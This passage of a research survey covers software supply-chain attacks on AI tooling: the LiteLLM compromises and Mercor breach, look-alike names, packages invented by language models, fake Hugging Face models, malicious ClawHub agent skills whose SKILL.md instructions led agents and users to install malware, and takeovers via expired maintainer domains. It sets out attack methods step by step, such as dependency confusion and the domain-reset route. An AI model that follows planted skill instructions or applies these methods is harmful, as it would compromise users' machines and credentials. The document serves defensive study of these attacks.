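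Callum McMahon, a researcher at FutureSearch, discovered the malware because it caused a crash, according to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026).

Accounts differ on how long the malicious versions were available. LiteLLM puts it at about 40 minutes and Snyk at about three hours. PyPI, which carried out the quarantine, gives 2 hours 32 minutes, of which 1 hour 19 minutes passed before anyone reported the problem. PyPI's figure is probably the best. LiteLLM told everyone who had installed the package before 16:00 UTC without specifying an exact version to check their machines.

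The number of downloads is uncertain for the same reason. InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026) reports more than 40,000. But PyPI estimated about 1,700 LiteLLM installations a minute, 40% to 50% of them without a fixed version. Over 2 hours 32 minutes, those without a fixed version would total between 100,000 and 130,000 downloads of the malicious versions. InfoQ's figure fits a window of about 40 minutes much better. Neither figure is a count of victims, because an automated build system may download the same package many times a day.

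Many of those affected had never chosen to install LiteLLM. LiteLLM warned that it could be installed as a transitive dependency of an agent framework or an MCP server. Users of its official Docker image, which bundles the gateway with everything it needs, were not affected because the image pinned its dependencies.

### The breach at Mercor

The most serious confirmed damage was at Mercor, a startup valued at $10 billion that recruits experts to produce training data for AI models. Its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026). At the end of March, Mercor confirmed that it had been breached through LiteLLM. It was the first organisation to publicly acknowledge being hit by TeamPCP's campaign, according to SANS Internet Storm Center (2026).

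The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have more than four terabytes of stolen data, including 939 gigabytes of source code, but Mercor did not confirm this. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports a class action on behalf of more than 40,000 people.

The AI labs were exposed through their supplier, Mercor. Its files could reveal information that a lab's competitors would like to have, including which tasks the lab was paying experts to write and how it judged the answers. Meta suspended its work with Mercor indefinitely. OpenAI continued its projects but investigated whether the breach had exposed its proprietary training data, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach*. The Next Web also reports an investigation at Anthropic, though an article republished by the Business and Human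 Rights Resource Centre says Anthropic declined to comment. The compromise spread from the Trivy scanner to LiteLLM, then to Mercor and its customers, so a lab would have been exposed even if it had checked every package on its own machines.

The LiteLLM attack was part of a longer campaign by TeamPCP. The group had already hit npm, Aqua Security's internal GitHub and the security company Checkmarx, and three days after LiteLLM it compromised Telnyx, a telephone-services library on PyPI (Datadog Security Labs). Australian police have since charged two men they allege are members of the group.

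### LiteLLM again, October 2026

After March, LiteLLM separated the stages of its build system, began replacing permanent publishing credentials with short-lived ones and started signing its Docker images. Seven months later, another attacker got in. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) explains that the attacker used a key LiteLLM had published by accident.

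On 27 May 2026 the master key to LiteLLM's Agent Platform was exposed in a configuration file in a public repository. The platform is an experimental system in which AI agents propose code changes on GitHub. Staff quickly noticed and removed the file, but they never cancelled the key, and on 10 October an attacker used it to enter the platform. The agents needed a GitHub token to submit their proposals, and staff had given them one belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. The attacker took this token and gained full control of every repository in the organisation. GitHub doesn't require a second login factor for tokens of this type, even for sensitive changes.

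The attacker then ran build jobs that revealed other stored secrets, including the tokens of two engineers. A release normally needed approval from a special account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. The company had relaxed this rule that week to publish bug fixes faster, so any two engineers could make a release. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. Keeping the rule might only have slowed the attack, because the owner's token let the attacker remove it.

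The malicious LiteLLM version 1.107.0 appeared at about 11:40 UTC on 21 October. PyPI had frozen it by 13:23, but the Docker images stayed up until 14:20 because LiteLLM first had to wake the people who could remove them. The official images had been safe in March, but this time LiteLLM's own release process built and signed the malware, so the images were infected too.

The cloud security company Wiz estimated about 49,000 downloads, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models stolen Amazon cloud credentials could access. Wiz recognised this as "LLMjacking", in which criminals run AI models on a victim's account at the victim's expense. By 26 October no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

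### Downloads and damage

| Theft | Malicious versions available for | Reported exposure | Confirmed damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qix, September 2025 | About 2 hours | Packages with over 2 billion weekly downloads | Thefts of roughly $1,000 or less |
| Shai-Hulud, September and November 2025 | Varied by package | Over 500 packages, then about 800 | Stolen secrets made public; $8.5 million loss that Trust Wallet linked to the second wave |
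| axios, March 2026 | About 3 hours | Over 400 million monthly downloads | Several Datadog components affected |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | 40 minutes to 3 hours, by different accounts | Over 40,000 downloads of the malicious versions | Breach at Mercor; Meta suspended work with it |
| keyv and flat-cache, August 2026 | More than an hour for most | Over 600 million and nearly 580 million monthly downloads | Malware in hundreds of other packages |
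| LiteLLM, October 2026 | 1 hour 43 minutes on PyPI | About 49,000 downloads of the malicious version | Attacker tried stolen cloud credentials; no confirmed breach |

The largest exposure figures measure a package's usual popularity, and only the two LiteLLM figures count downloads of the malicious versions. The harm has depended more on what the malware did than on the size of its audience. The Qix attacker had by far the largest audience but attempted a theft that rarely worked. The March attack on LiteLLM had a much smaller audience and collected credentials that gave access to other systems. Publicly confirmed cases are also an incomplete measure of harm, because victims may not know how an intruder got their passwords, and companies that do know have reasons not to disclose it.

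Removing a malicious version does not end the risk, because stolen credentials keep working until someone cancels them, which can take months. In one case, an attacker used a developer's GitHub account to replace the cloud company OVHcloud's command-line program with a version that stole secrets. Researchers traced the account's theft to March, about seven months before Kovacs (2026) reported the attack in *Hijacked Developer Account Used to Plant Stealer in OVHcloud CLI*.

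Companies with security departments have also lost control of packages. In June 2026, attackers put backdoors in 32 packages under Red Hat's official name on npm (Mascellino, 2026, *Attackers Hijack Red Hat npm Scope to Steal Cloud Secrets*). Amazon has linked four npm attacks to Sapphire Sleet, a state-backed North Korean group (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Amazon Links Four npm Supply-Chain Attacks to North Korea’s Sapphire Sleet*).

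Attackers also increasingly release malware through a project's normal build process. The malicious keyv release carried a valid provenance attestation, a signed statement of which source code and build process produced a file. *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (Socket, 2026) describes ten malicious versions with valid attestations, and *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) describes another such package. The axios attacker had instead published directly from the stolen account, which made the release visibly different from earlier ones.

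### Accounts on model hubs and agent registries

On Hugging Face, an access token with write permission is enough to upload a new version of a model. In December 2023 the security company Lasso reported finding 1,681 working Hugging Face tokens in public code on GitHub and Hugging Face. Of these, 655 had write permission, and 77 of those gave access to organisations' accounts. The researchers could have changed Meta's Llama models and the Pythia models from the research group EleutherAI, both of which had millions of downloads. They warned the owners, who cancelled the tokens.

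Thieves may also get tokens from the hub itself. In May 2024 Hugging Face disclosed that someone had broken into Spaces, its service for hosting small AI applications. It suspected that the intruder had read some of the secrets that users stored there, and it cancelled the Hugging Face tokens among them. Both the study and the break-in show that outsiders could get working credentials, but neither establishes that anyone replaced a model with a malicious one. Such a replacement could take longer to notice than the LiteLLM malware did. Altered weights in a safe file format don't steal passwords or contact a server, so they leave fewer traces for a scanner or an alert user to find.

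Libraries that people use to train and call models have already been taken over. Attackers compromised the PyPI package of PyTorch Lightning, a tool for training models, in April 2026, according to Chainguard. On 11 May a wave of Mini Shai-Hulud, a later form of the worm, reached more than 170 npm packages and two on PyPI, including `mistralai`, Mistral's official library for using its models (LiteLLM).

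Most entries in the MCP registry point to a package on npm, PyPI or a similar service, so an attacker can usually compromise an MCP server by stealing the package maintainer's account, without needing an account on the registry. This happened in the second Shai-Hulud wave, when the infected npm packages included the MCP server of Postman, a company that makes tools for software developers. Hosting companies are another target. In 2025 the security company GitGuardian found that a flaw in Smithery, which hosts MCP servers, exposed a credential controlling more than 3,000 of them. Smithery fixed the flaw, and GitGuardian saw no sign that anyone else had used it.

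Agent skills depend heavily on GitHub accounts, which authors also use to sign in to ClawHub. An attacker with a skill author's GitHub account can therefore rewrite instructions that users have already approved. In November 2026, one campaign used 4,837 stolen GitHub accounts to target 61,764 repositories for developers' credentials and cloud keys (Ahmed, 2026, *Hackers Use 4,837 Stolen GitHub Accounts to Target 61,764 Repositories*). If any of those accounts also published skills, the attackers would have had a way into the agents that use those skills.

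## Look-alike and impersonating names

An attacker who can't steal an account can publish under a name that people or programs mistake for one they trust. This takes almost no effort, because registries let anyone with an account choose nearly any unused name.

### Kinds of name confusion

In typosquatting, the simplest kind, an attacker registers a misspelled name such as `colourama` to catch people who want `colorama`, a Python package for coloured text. An attacker can also reorder the words of a name, turning `python-nmap` into `nmap-python`, or borrow a well-known brand. *ConfuGuard* (Jiang, Çakar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of `facebook-llama/Llama-2-7b-chat-hf`, which imitates a model from Meta's real account, `meta-llama`. The npm package `postmark-mcp`, an MCP server, borrowed the name of the email service Postmark.

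In dependency confusion, an attacker publishes a package under the exact name of one that a company keeps in its private registry. Suppose a bank has an internal package called `bank-ledger`, at version 2.1. If the bank's installer also searches npm and picks the highest version it finds, an attacker can publish `bank-ledger` 99.0 there and the bank's machines will fetch it. In 2021 the security researcher Alex Birsan used this method to run harmless code inside Apple, Microsoft and dozens of other companies.

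Language models that write code sometimes name a package that doesn't exist, and an attacker can register the invented name and wait for developers to install it. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation with coining the term "slopsquatting" for this attack.

### What edit distance catches

Most detectors start from the edit distance between two names, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. ConfuGuard, the detector that Jiang and colleagues built, treats a distance of two or less from a popular name as suspicious. Applied to some of their examples, that threshold gives mixed results:

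| Kind | Real name | Look-alike | Edits | Flagged at two or less? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelling | `crypto` | `crypt` | 1 | Yes |
| Alternate spelling | `colorama` | `colourama` | 1 | Yes |
| Misspelled account | `TheBloke` | `TheBlock` | 2 | Yes |
| Similar meaning | `bz2file` | `bzip` | 4 | No |
| Borrowed brand | `meta-llama` | `facebook-llama` | 7 | No |
| Reordered words | `python-nmap` | `nmap-python` | 10 | No |
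| Harmless pun | `matplotlib` | `catplotlib` | 1 | Yes, wrongly |

This method cannot detect dependency confusion, in which an uploaded package has the same name as a company's private package. A public registry has no list of such private packages to compare with new uploads.

The method also works less well for models than for packages. Small changes to a package name can signal typosquatting, but detectors that rely on them will miss some attacks on models, according to *I see models being a whole other thing* (2023). Legitimate model names also often differ by a single character, as Meta's `Llama-2-7b` and `Llama-2-70b` do.

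### Attacks and false alarms on package registries

In 2016 Nikolai Tschacher, a master's student at the University of Hamburg, tested whether people install packages with misspelled names. He uploaded about 200 packages with names close to popular ones to npm, PyPI and RubyGems, the registry for the Ruby language. Each contained a harmless program that contacted him when someone installed the package. Over several months he received more than 45,000 reports from over 17,000 internet addresses, and at more than 40% of those addresses the program had run with administrator rights. The number of addresses is not an exact count of people, and some reports probably came from automated systems, but his code still ran on thousands of machines.

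In 2023, Neupane and colleagues classified the tricks behind real attacks on the same three registries and built Typomind, a detector that compares the meanings of the words in a name as well as their spelling. Jiang and colleagues later used 1,239 of these attacks to compare detection methods. Edit distance alone caught 80% of them, a general-purpose model of word similarity caught 85%, and a version trained on package names caught 90%.

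That test was easier than real use because its harmless pairs were unrelated names chosen at random, whereas registries hold many legitimate packages with similar names. *I Know What You Imported Last Summer* (2021) searched PyPI for pairs of names up to three edits apart and found that the same author owned both packages in 15% of them. The remaining pairs could be anything from attacks to coincidences.

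False alarms are the main difficulty in detecting look-alike names. Neupane and colleagues reported 640,482 packages with suspicious names but no detected malware. Jiang and colleagues examined 601 of these and judged 464 (77%) harmless. They suspected that the other 137 were meant for later attacks. Attackers do sometimes add malware later. Of 240 npm look-alikes that carried malware, 32 received it at least five days after their first release.

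ConfuGuard checks a suspicious package's description, maintainers and version history to reduce false alarms. Jiang and colleagues report that this cut the false-alarm rate from 77% to 13%, but the 13% is too low because it divides 72 false alarms by all 543 packages. Among the 463 harmless packages, the rate was about 16%. The checks also missed roughly one in eight of the known attacks they could assess.

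A security company then used ConfuGuard for three months. Its analysts confirmed 301 threats among the 1,561 packages the tool flagged. They labelled the other 1,260 false positives, mainly because they had not reviewed cases without visible malware. Only 63 of the 301 contained malware, and 230 were suspected of being set up for later attacks. The detector gives analysts a useful list of packages to review, but a registry that blocked every package on it would turn away many honest publishers.

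### Names invented by language models

Later work on invented package names builds on a measurement by Spracklen and colleagues (2025). They gave 16 models from 2023 and 2024 about 40,000 programming questions, half in Python and half in JavaScript, and collected 576,000 code samples. On average, 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. The models invented 205,474 different names.

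Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put the same questions to five newer models in April 2026:

| Model | Share of package mentions that were invented |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.0% |

DeepSeek's model is open, so the large gap between open and commercial models has closed, at least among leading models. But the best rate is no better than that of GPT-4 Turbo in the 2024 test, where 3.6% of the package names it gave did not exist. The real rate may be somewhat higher, because the questions had been public since January 2025 and the newer models may have been trained on them. However, the models answered without checking the registry, and a coding agent that does check it could avoid most of these mistakes.

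All five models invented the same 104 names. An attacker who registers one of these can reach users of several companies' models at once. Just over half of the 104 are one edit away from a real package's name, so an edit-distance check would flag them.

Attackers have been slow to use the opportunity. Churilov accidentally left the list of shared names public for six months, and only one of the 104 was registered, about the same rate as for names that had never been public (24 of 2,178). The study's main comparison was too small to detect a rise of less than about tenfold. If the registered names come up about as often as the others, four to six of every 10,000 package mentions would lead to a name registered during those six months. At least one of the 25 registrations carried malware, but the study did not inspect the contents of most of the others.

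Older attacks add to the danger. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

A common defence is to check that a package exists before installing it. This fails once an attacker has registered the name, and sometimes even before then, because the wrong name already belongs to another package. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) used 300 prompts to test coding models that people run on their own computers. Half of the wrong names they flagged already existed on PyPI as low-quality look-alikes of well-known projects. One was `pil`, an easy wrong guess because the real imaging package is called Pillow but programs import it as `PIL`.

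Models also have to guess when a user gives only half of a name. A request to "clone librepods" omits the GitHub account that owns the repository, so a coding agent may fill it in from memory. In *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026), models invented the owner for 92% of recently popular repositories. Some of the invented addresses were available to register, and coding assistants downloaded from them, which would let an attacker who registered one feed instructions to the agent. Recent repositories are a hard test because many appeared after the models' training data ended, but they are also the ones people are most likely to be trying out. Model names on Hugging Face also combine an owner and a short name, so an agent given only the short name may make the same mistake.

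### Impersonation on Hugging Face

*I see models being a whole other thing* could not cite any typosquatting incidents on a model hub. Researchers have since reported several. Protect AI's *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* describes people registering organisation names on Hugging Face that resemble or exactly match those of known companies. When Jiang and colleagues extended their detector to the hub, it flagged a copy of a Mistral model under the account TheBlock. The genuine version, from TheBloke, had 92,000 downloads a month. TheBloke is known for converting other developers' models, so users had little reason to expect a company's name on the account.

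The most visible case imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a tool that finds and removes personal information in text. OpenAI released it in April 2026 (The Hacker News (2026)), and the official version is at `openai/privacy-filter`. On 7 May, researchers at the security company HiddenLayer found malware at `Open-OSS/privacy-filter` (*Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026)). The attacker had copied OpenAI's description almost word for word and used the same repository name, under an account name four character edits from `openai`.

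The fake description included instructions to download the repository and run the script `start.bat` on Windows, or a Python program. On Windows the program fetched and ran an infostealer, malware that collects saved passwords and similar data. heise online's *Infostealer on AI platform Hugging Face disguised as OpenAI repository* reports that the repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list within 18 hours. Hugging Face then removed it.

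A second campaign began in September 2026 and targeted people who run models on servers with graphics processors. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the security company Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories under seven accounts. Most of the repositories posed as small test versions of Alibaba's Qwen2. The attack relied on `trust_remote_code`, a setting that allows Python code supplied with a model to run on the user's machine. When the setting was on, the malware ran before the model loaded.

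The most downloaded fake, `MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny`, contained no model. Its script installed a program that mined cryptocurrency, disguised it as a Linux system process and restarted it if anyone stopped it. Some versions also gave the attacker remote access to the machine. Hugging Face and ModelScope, a Chinese model hub, removed the first accounts after complaints, but 19 new repositories appeared within days. When Antipov's article came out, one copy was still available.

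ConfuGuard's name search would probably have skipped this repository. Its designers excluded Hugging Face names in which both the account and the model differ from the original, because they thought such names were unlikely to fool anyone and had seen no such attacks. Neither the account nor the model name in `MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny` matches an official name such as `Qwen/Qwen2-7B`, but the familiar brand in the model's name was evidently enough to fool some users.

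### How many of the downloads were real

The fake Privacy Filter showed about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* quotes HiddenLayer as saying the figures were "almost certainly artificially inflated". heise online reports that the likes came largely from automated accounts. The inflation was part of the attack, since a high count makes a repository look trustworthy and may help it climb the trending list.

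Nobody has published an estimate of the genuine downloads, but other fakes suggest roughly how many an obscure one attracts. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (halaali198, 2026) reports that a different fake Qwen2 model had 108 downloads after three days in March 2026. In Pluto's campaign, `qwen2-tiny` accounted for 28,412 of a little over 32,000 downloads, so the other 30 repositories averaged roughly 120 to 150 each.

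The fake Privacy Filter must have attracted many more real visitors than these did, because it copied a newly released OpenAI product and topped a public ranking. The number of real visitors could be from hundreds to tens of thousands. Only those who also ran the script on Windows were at risk from the infostealer.

The attacker may have inflated the large download count for `qwen2-tiny`, or automated tests may have downloaded the tiny model repeatedly. Antipov reports the researchers' warning that downloads don't equal infected servers. The attacker's earnings are better evidence that some infections took place. Pluto estimated that the main wallet had received about $5,000, and its researchers saw nine machines, probably from one computing cluster, start mining at the same moment. The machines stopped about six minutes later, possibly because an administrator had intervened.

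### ClawHavoc

The largest known campaign of this kind targeted ClawHub, the skill registry for the OpenClaw agent. In late January 2026, attackers registered as developers and began uploading skills disguised as cryptocurrency bots and productivity tools. Publishing required only a GitHub account more than a week old, according to VPNCentral's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills*.

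Some of the names were one-character misspellings of popular skills, and many of the skills had the same description with only the name changed (SkillSafe's *ClawHavoc*). Other skills had new names and offered something people wanted. The campaign therefore mixed typosquatting with ordinary malware, and nobody has published a reliable breakdown.

The attack usually worked through a skill's SKILL.md file, where normal-looking instructions included steps that downloaded malware. SC Media's *Massive OpenClaw supply chain attack floods OpenClaw with malicious skills* identifies the method as ClickFix, in which the attacker persuades people to run a harmful command by presenting it as a repair or a routine step. One group of skills installed Atomic macOS Stealer, a password-collecting program that criminals could rent for about $500 a month.

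Oren Yomtov, a researcher at the security company Koi, used his own OpenClaw agent to help audit all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub. They found 341 malicious skills, 335 of which seemed to belong to a single campaign (SC Media). Koi announced the discovery on 1 February. ClawHub's operators removed many of the skills, but the attackers kept uploading more. By 16 February, the registry had grown to more than 10,700 skills and Koi's count of malicious ones had risen to 824 (Koi, 2026). The new malicious skills included PDF tools, coding agents and fake security scanners.

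The best-known count of malicious skills on ClawHub, at least 1,184, comes from *ClawHavoc*, by the Chinese security company Antiy. It covers skills that had appeared on the registry over time, including some that were already gone. VPNCentral reports that researchers had linked these skills to 12 accounts by 5 February, and that one account had uploaded 677 of them. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, reports that the security company Bitdefender found malicious code in about 17% of the skills it analysed from the registry's first weeks. *ClawdPwned*, an independent audit, found 49 likely malicious skills among 2,556, or about 2%.

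| Count by | Skills examined | Malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, 1 February | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% |
| Koi, 16 February | Over 10,700 | 824 | About 7.7% |
| Antiy | Includes removed skills | At least 1,184 | Not comparable |
| Bitdefender | Sample from the first weeks | Not given | About 17% |
| *ClawdPwned* | 2,556 | 49 | 1.9% |

Most of these figures can be true at once. The share of malicious skills depends heavily on the date, because the registry nearly quadrupled in two weeks while its operators were deleting skills. An audit after a round of removals would find far fewer malicious skills than one before it. Antiy's total and Koi's later one differ by 360 skills, and how each study counted the single account with 677 uploads could explain the whole difference. The studies may also have set different thresholds for calling a skill malicious.

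The number of accounts, twelve, is more informative than the number of skills, 1,184, because the skills were largely copies. The high total shows how easily a few people could fill a registry, and some of the accounts may have belonged to the same person. None of these counts measures how many people were victims. VPNCentral says that many of the skills had thousands of downloads, but download counts on ClawHub, like those on Hugging Face, don't measure infections.

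### Naming rules

npm has blocked one type of look-alike since December 2017. A new package can't have a name that differs from an existing one only in punctuation, so nobody can publish `reactnative` beside `react-native`. The rule came four months after the discovery of `crossenv`, a malicious copy of `cross-env`. PyPI treats capitals, hyphens, underscores and dots as equivalent, and it also keeps a list of prohibited names. Neither registry's punctuation rule stops someone from reordering words or borrowing a brand.

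The best evidence that such rules help comes from the names that models invent. In April 2026 Churilov sent PyPI's security team an early version of the list of names that all five models had invented. The team replied that 41 of them could still be registered under its rules. The list had 121 PyPI names in Churilov's data, so outsiders could not register about two-thirds of them. This fraction is approximate because some of the 121 later turned out to be import names of real packages. On npm, the security company Socket judged that an attacker could register 12 of the 18 names on the list.

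Four of the npm names were safe because they began with `@ember/`. npm calls such a prefix a scope, and only its owner can publish under it. Companies can protect their internal packages from dependency confusion by naming them under a scope they own on the public registry.

Reserving names also helps after an attack. When npm removes a malicious package, it can leave an empty placeholder that stops anyone else from using the name. In Churilov's test, models suggested thirteen names held by such placeholders. Without the placeholders, an attacker could have registered those names again and waited for the models to recommend them.

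These measures work less well on model hubs, where account names are unique but anyone can reuse the model name that follows. The rules allow both `openai/privacy-filter` and `Open-OSS/privacy-filter` to exist. Hugging Face instead offers a badge for organisations whose identity it has verified. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found this and the hub's other safeguards incomplete or not widely adopted. If few organisations have a badge, users can infer very little from a missing one, and independent developers have no company identity to verify. The badge also helps only people who look for it, and a program that loads a model by name doesn't check for one.

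## Abandoned projects and reclaimed names

Maintainers change jobs, lose interest or die, and companies close or merge. Their packages and models usually stay online, and other people's software keeps fetching them by name. Nobody fixes newly discovered flaws in these abandoned projects, and an outsider may be able to take over the old owner's email address or account name and publish under the original name instead of a look-alike.

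### Finished, neglected and abandoned projects

A package that has shown little activity for a long time may be finished, neglected or abandoned. The maintainer of a finished package has stopped changing it because it works, but would still answer a security report. The maintainer of a neglected package is still around but can't keep up. *Dumb Ways for an Open Source Project to Die* describes maintainers who keep merging typo fixes for years while leaving open anything that needs a design decision. An abandoned package has nobody left who would respond.

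Outsiders often can't tell a finished package from an abandoned one until they report a problem, so the number of packages counted as abandoned depends heavily on the rule researchers choose. *Security Issues in Language-based Sofware Ecosystems* (Vaidya, De Carli and colleagues, 2019) counted every package as abandoned if it had gone 12 months without a release. It warned that this probably overestimates abandonment, because many npm packages are only a few lines long and may need no further work. *What are Weak Links in the npm Supply Chain?* (Zahan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2021) waited two years before calling a package inactive. *Understanding the Response to Open-Source Dependency Abandonment in the npm Ecosystem* (Miller, Jahanshahi and colleagues) looked for clear evidence that maintenance had ended.

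| Study | Packages | Rule | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaidya and colleagues | All of npm and PyPI, around the end of 2018 | No release for 12 months | About 61% of npm, 57% of PyPI |
| Zahan and colleagues | Nearly all of npm, June 2021 | No change for two years | 58.7% |
| Zahan and colleagues | 14,892 popular npm packages | No change for two years | 38% |
| Miller and colleagues | 28,100 widely used npm packages, 2015 to 2020 | An announced end, or two years of regular activity followed by two years of none | 15% |

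The 15% is closer to a minimum than a best estimate. The activity rule needs two years of data before and after a package goes quiet, so it could only detect packages that went quiet in the middle two of the six years. Miller and colleagues also left out 7,124 widely used packages that had never been active enough to judge. If maintainers had abandoned all of those too, the share would have been about 32%.

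Popularity gives some protection across npm as a whole, judging by the gap between 58.7% and 38%, but it doesn't help much in choosing among packages that are already popular. Miller and colleagues found that the abandoned ones had about as many downloads and GitHub stars as the others, so a developer could not have avoided them by checking those figures.

The most relevant figure for takeovers is the number of packages whose maintainers are all inactive. Zahan and colleagues found 645 popular packages none of whose maintainers had updated anything on npm in two years. That is about 4% of their sample of popular packages, far lower than any of the shares for inactive packages, because many inactive packages belong to people who are still active on other projects.

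### Flaws that stay unfixed

Abandonment can make a dependency look healthier than it is. Many tools assess a package by its version lag, which is how far the installed version is behind the newest one. Once a project stops releasing versions, anyone who has the last one appears up to date, even if it contains a known flaw. *MALTA* (Panter and Eisty, 2026) distinguishes lag that an update would fix from "terminal" lag, where no update will ever come.

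A study of 11,047 Debian packages scored each one on recent code changes, responses to outside contributions and signs of abandonment such as an archived repository. Of the packages rated low risk on version lag alone, 62.2% became high risk under the new score. Those packages had gone an average of 2,019 days, or five and a half years, without a code change. Some are presumably complete rather than abandoned, and the score separated active projects from declining ones only moderately well (0.783, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Still, the result shows that a low version lag is weak evidence that anyone would fix the next flaw.

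Developers who depend on an abandoned package seldom remove it. Miller and colleagues identified 4,108 abandoned packages and estimated that 283,207 GitHub projects depended directly on one of them at the time. About 78,000 of those projects were still active afterwards. In a sample of 2,288 active projects, 419 (18%) had removed the package by September 2023, after an average of 13.5 months. Measured the same way, and excluding updates that a version range would accept automatically, developers installed 17% of ordinary updates and 44% of security patches. They therefore treated abandonment about as urgently as a routine new version.

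These figures cover only direct dependencies in public projects. Warning people may still be practical, because the average abandoned package had only 19 active projects that depended on it directly. If those projects replaced it, the projects that depend on them would benefit too.

At any given time, projects were 1.58 times as likely to remove a package whose maintainer had announced the end of maintenance as one abandoned without notice (95% confidence interval 1.26 to 1.98). The comparison adjusted for differences between the dependent projects, such as their age and size, but not for differences between the packages. Maintainers who leave a notice may also recommend a replacement, which would make removal easier, so the notice itself may explain only part of the difference.

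Leaving an abandoned package in place can be reasonable. *Designing Abandabot*, based on interviews with 22 maintainers, reports that how much abandonment matters depends on how deeply a project relies on the package, whether alternatives exist, how important the function is, and outside pressures. A project can put off replacing a package that formats dates in a private report, but probably not one that checks passwords on a public website.

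### Old models and new loading code

Model weights don't decay, so a model can go years without an update and still work as it did on its first day. Publishers often upload a model once and never update it. A 12-month inactivity rule would therefore class many usable models on Hugging Face as abandoned.

The software that loads a model's weights changes, and old versions have flaws. Before version 2.6, released in January 2025, the machine-learning library PyTorch had a flaw that let a malicious model file run code even in the loading mode meant to prevent this. If an abandoned model comes with its own Python code that works only with an older PyTorch, its users have to repair the code themselves, stop using the model, or stay on a version with a known flaw. Models in the safetensors format that need no code of their own are much less exposed, since the people who maintain the main libraries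 usually keep common model designs working.

The weights can also contain a problem that someone discovers later, such as a hidden backdoor. If the owner has gone, nobody is left to withdraw the model or warn the people who copied it.

### How an expired domain becomes a stolen account

A departed maintainer's account can fall to an outsider without any phishing. The weak point is an email address at the maintainer's own domain, which someone has to keep paying for:

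1. The maintainer, or the company that owned the domain, stops renewing it, and it goes back on sale.
2. An attacker buys it and directs its email to a new mailbox.
3. The attacker asks npm to reset the password of the maintainer's account, and the reset link arrives in that mailbox.
4. The attacker logs in and can publish new versions of every package the account controls.

The last step fails if the account has a second login factor, or if the email address in the package's public information differs from the one npm uses for the account.

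Zahan and colleagues measured how many npm maintainers were vulnerable to this. They checked which of the roughly 93,000 email domains in npm's public data from June 2021 were offered by a domain seller. An automated search returned 5,346 domains, but many were not actually for sale, so they checked them all by hand. That left 2,818 maintainers whose domains were for sale, and who owned 8,494 packages. The researchers reported the problem to npm.

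Most of these packages were obscure, with an average of 2.4 direct dependents. But 33 of them were among npm's most popular, and 12,637 other packages depended on those. The researchers also narrowed the list as an attacker would, by looking only for popular packages that had become inactive. That left 15 domains, which would give an attacker access to accounts with rights to 899 packages. The researchers didn't attempt any takeovers, and public data doesn't show which accounts had a second login factor, so the number of accounts an attacker could have entered was probably lower.

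### node-ipc, May 2026

On 14 May 2026 an account named atiertant published three malicious versions of node-ipc, an npm package that lets programs exchange messages. Carta (2026), in *node-ipc Compromised*, reports that the package had twelve maintainers on npm, including atiertant. That account had last published anything in April 2022 and had never before released a version of node-ipc. The three versions appeared within 55 seconds and, like the malicious axios releases, covered two version lines.

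The malware searched for more than 100 types of sensitive file, including cloud credentials and the settings of AI tools, according to OSV's *MAL-2026-3744* (2026). It ran when a program loaded node-ipc, so blocking install scripts would not have stopped it. Carta writes that it activated only in a program whose main file had a particular name, which would mean the attacker had a specific target. But StepSecurity found in an early analysis that it ran every time a program loaded the package.

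The account's email address was at atlantis-software.net, a domain tied to a company that seems to have closed. Someone re-registered the domain and set it up to receive email. Carta dates this to 10 March, while Snyk's *Malicious node-ipc versions published to npm in suspected maintainer account compromise* (2026) repeats reports that it happened on 7 May.

npm's public records confirm which account published the malware, and domain records show the new registration. The password reset is an inference. Carta says plainly that nobody at his company observed one, and Snyk treats the domain as a lead rather than proof. StepSecurity had also considered whether someone added the account to the project specifically for this attack. The expired domain remains the best explanation, because it accounts for why an account that had been silent for four years came back to life within weeks of the domain's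 re-registration.

How much a warning could have achieved depends on which date is right. Carta's company sells a monitoring tool that flagged the account on 29 April. If the domain changed hands in March, the attacker could already have controlled the mailbox by then. If it changed hands on 7 May, anyone who acted on the warning had eight days to buy the domain first. In either case, node-ipc's other maintainers could have prevented the attack by removing a colleague who had been inactive for years.

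### Reclaimed names on Hugging Face

Account names can also become available again after an account is deleted. In 2018 the owner of go-bindata, a popular tool for the Go programming language, deleted their GitHub account, and someone else registered the same name. Go programs fetch packages by address, so old references then pointed to the new owner's account. Vaidya and colleagues include the case in their list of attacks, though they record no malicious code or known motive.

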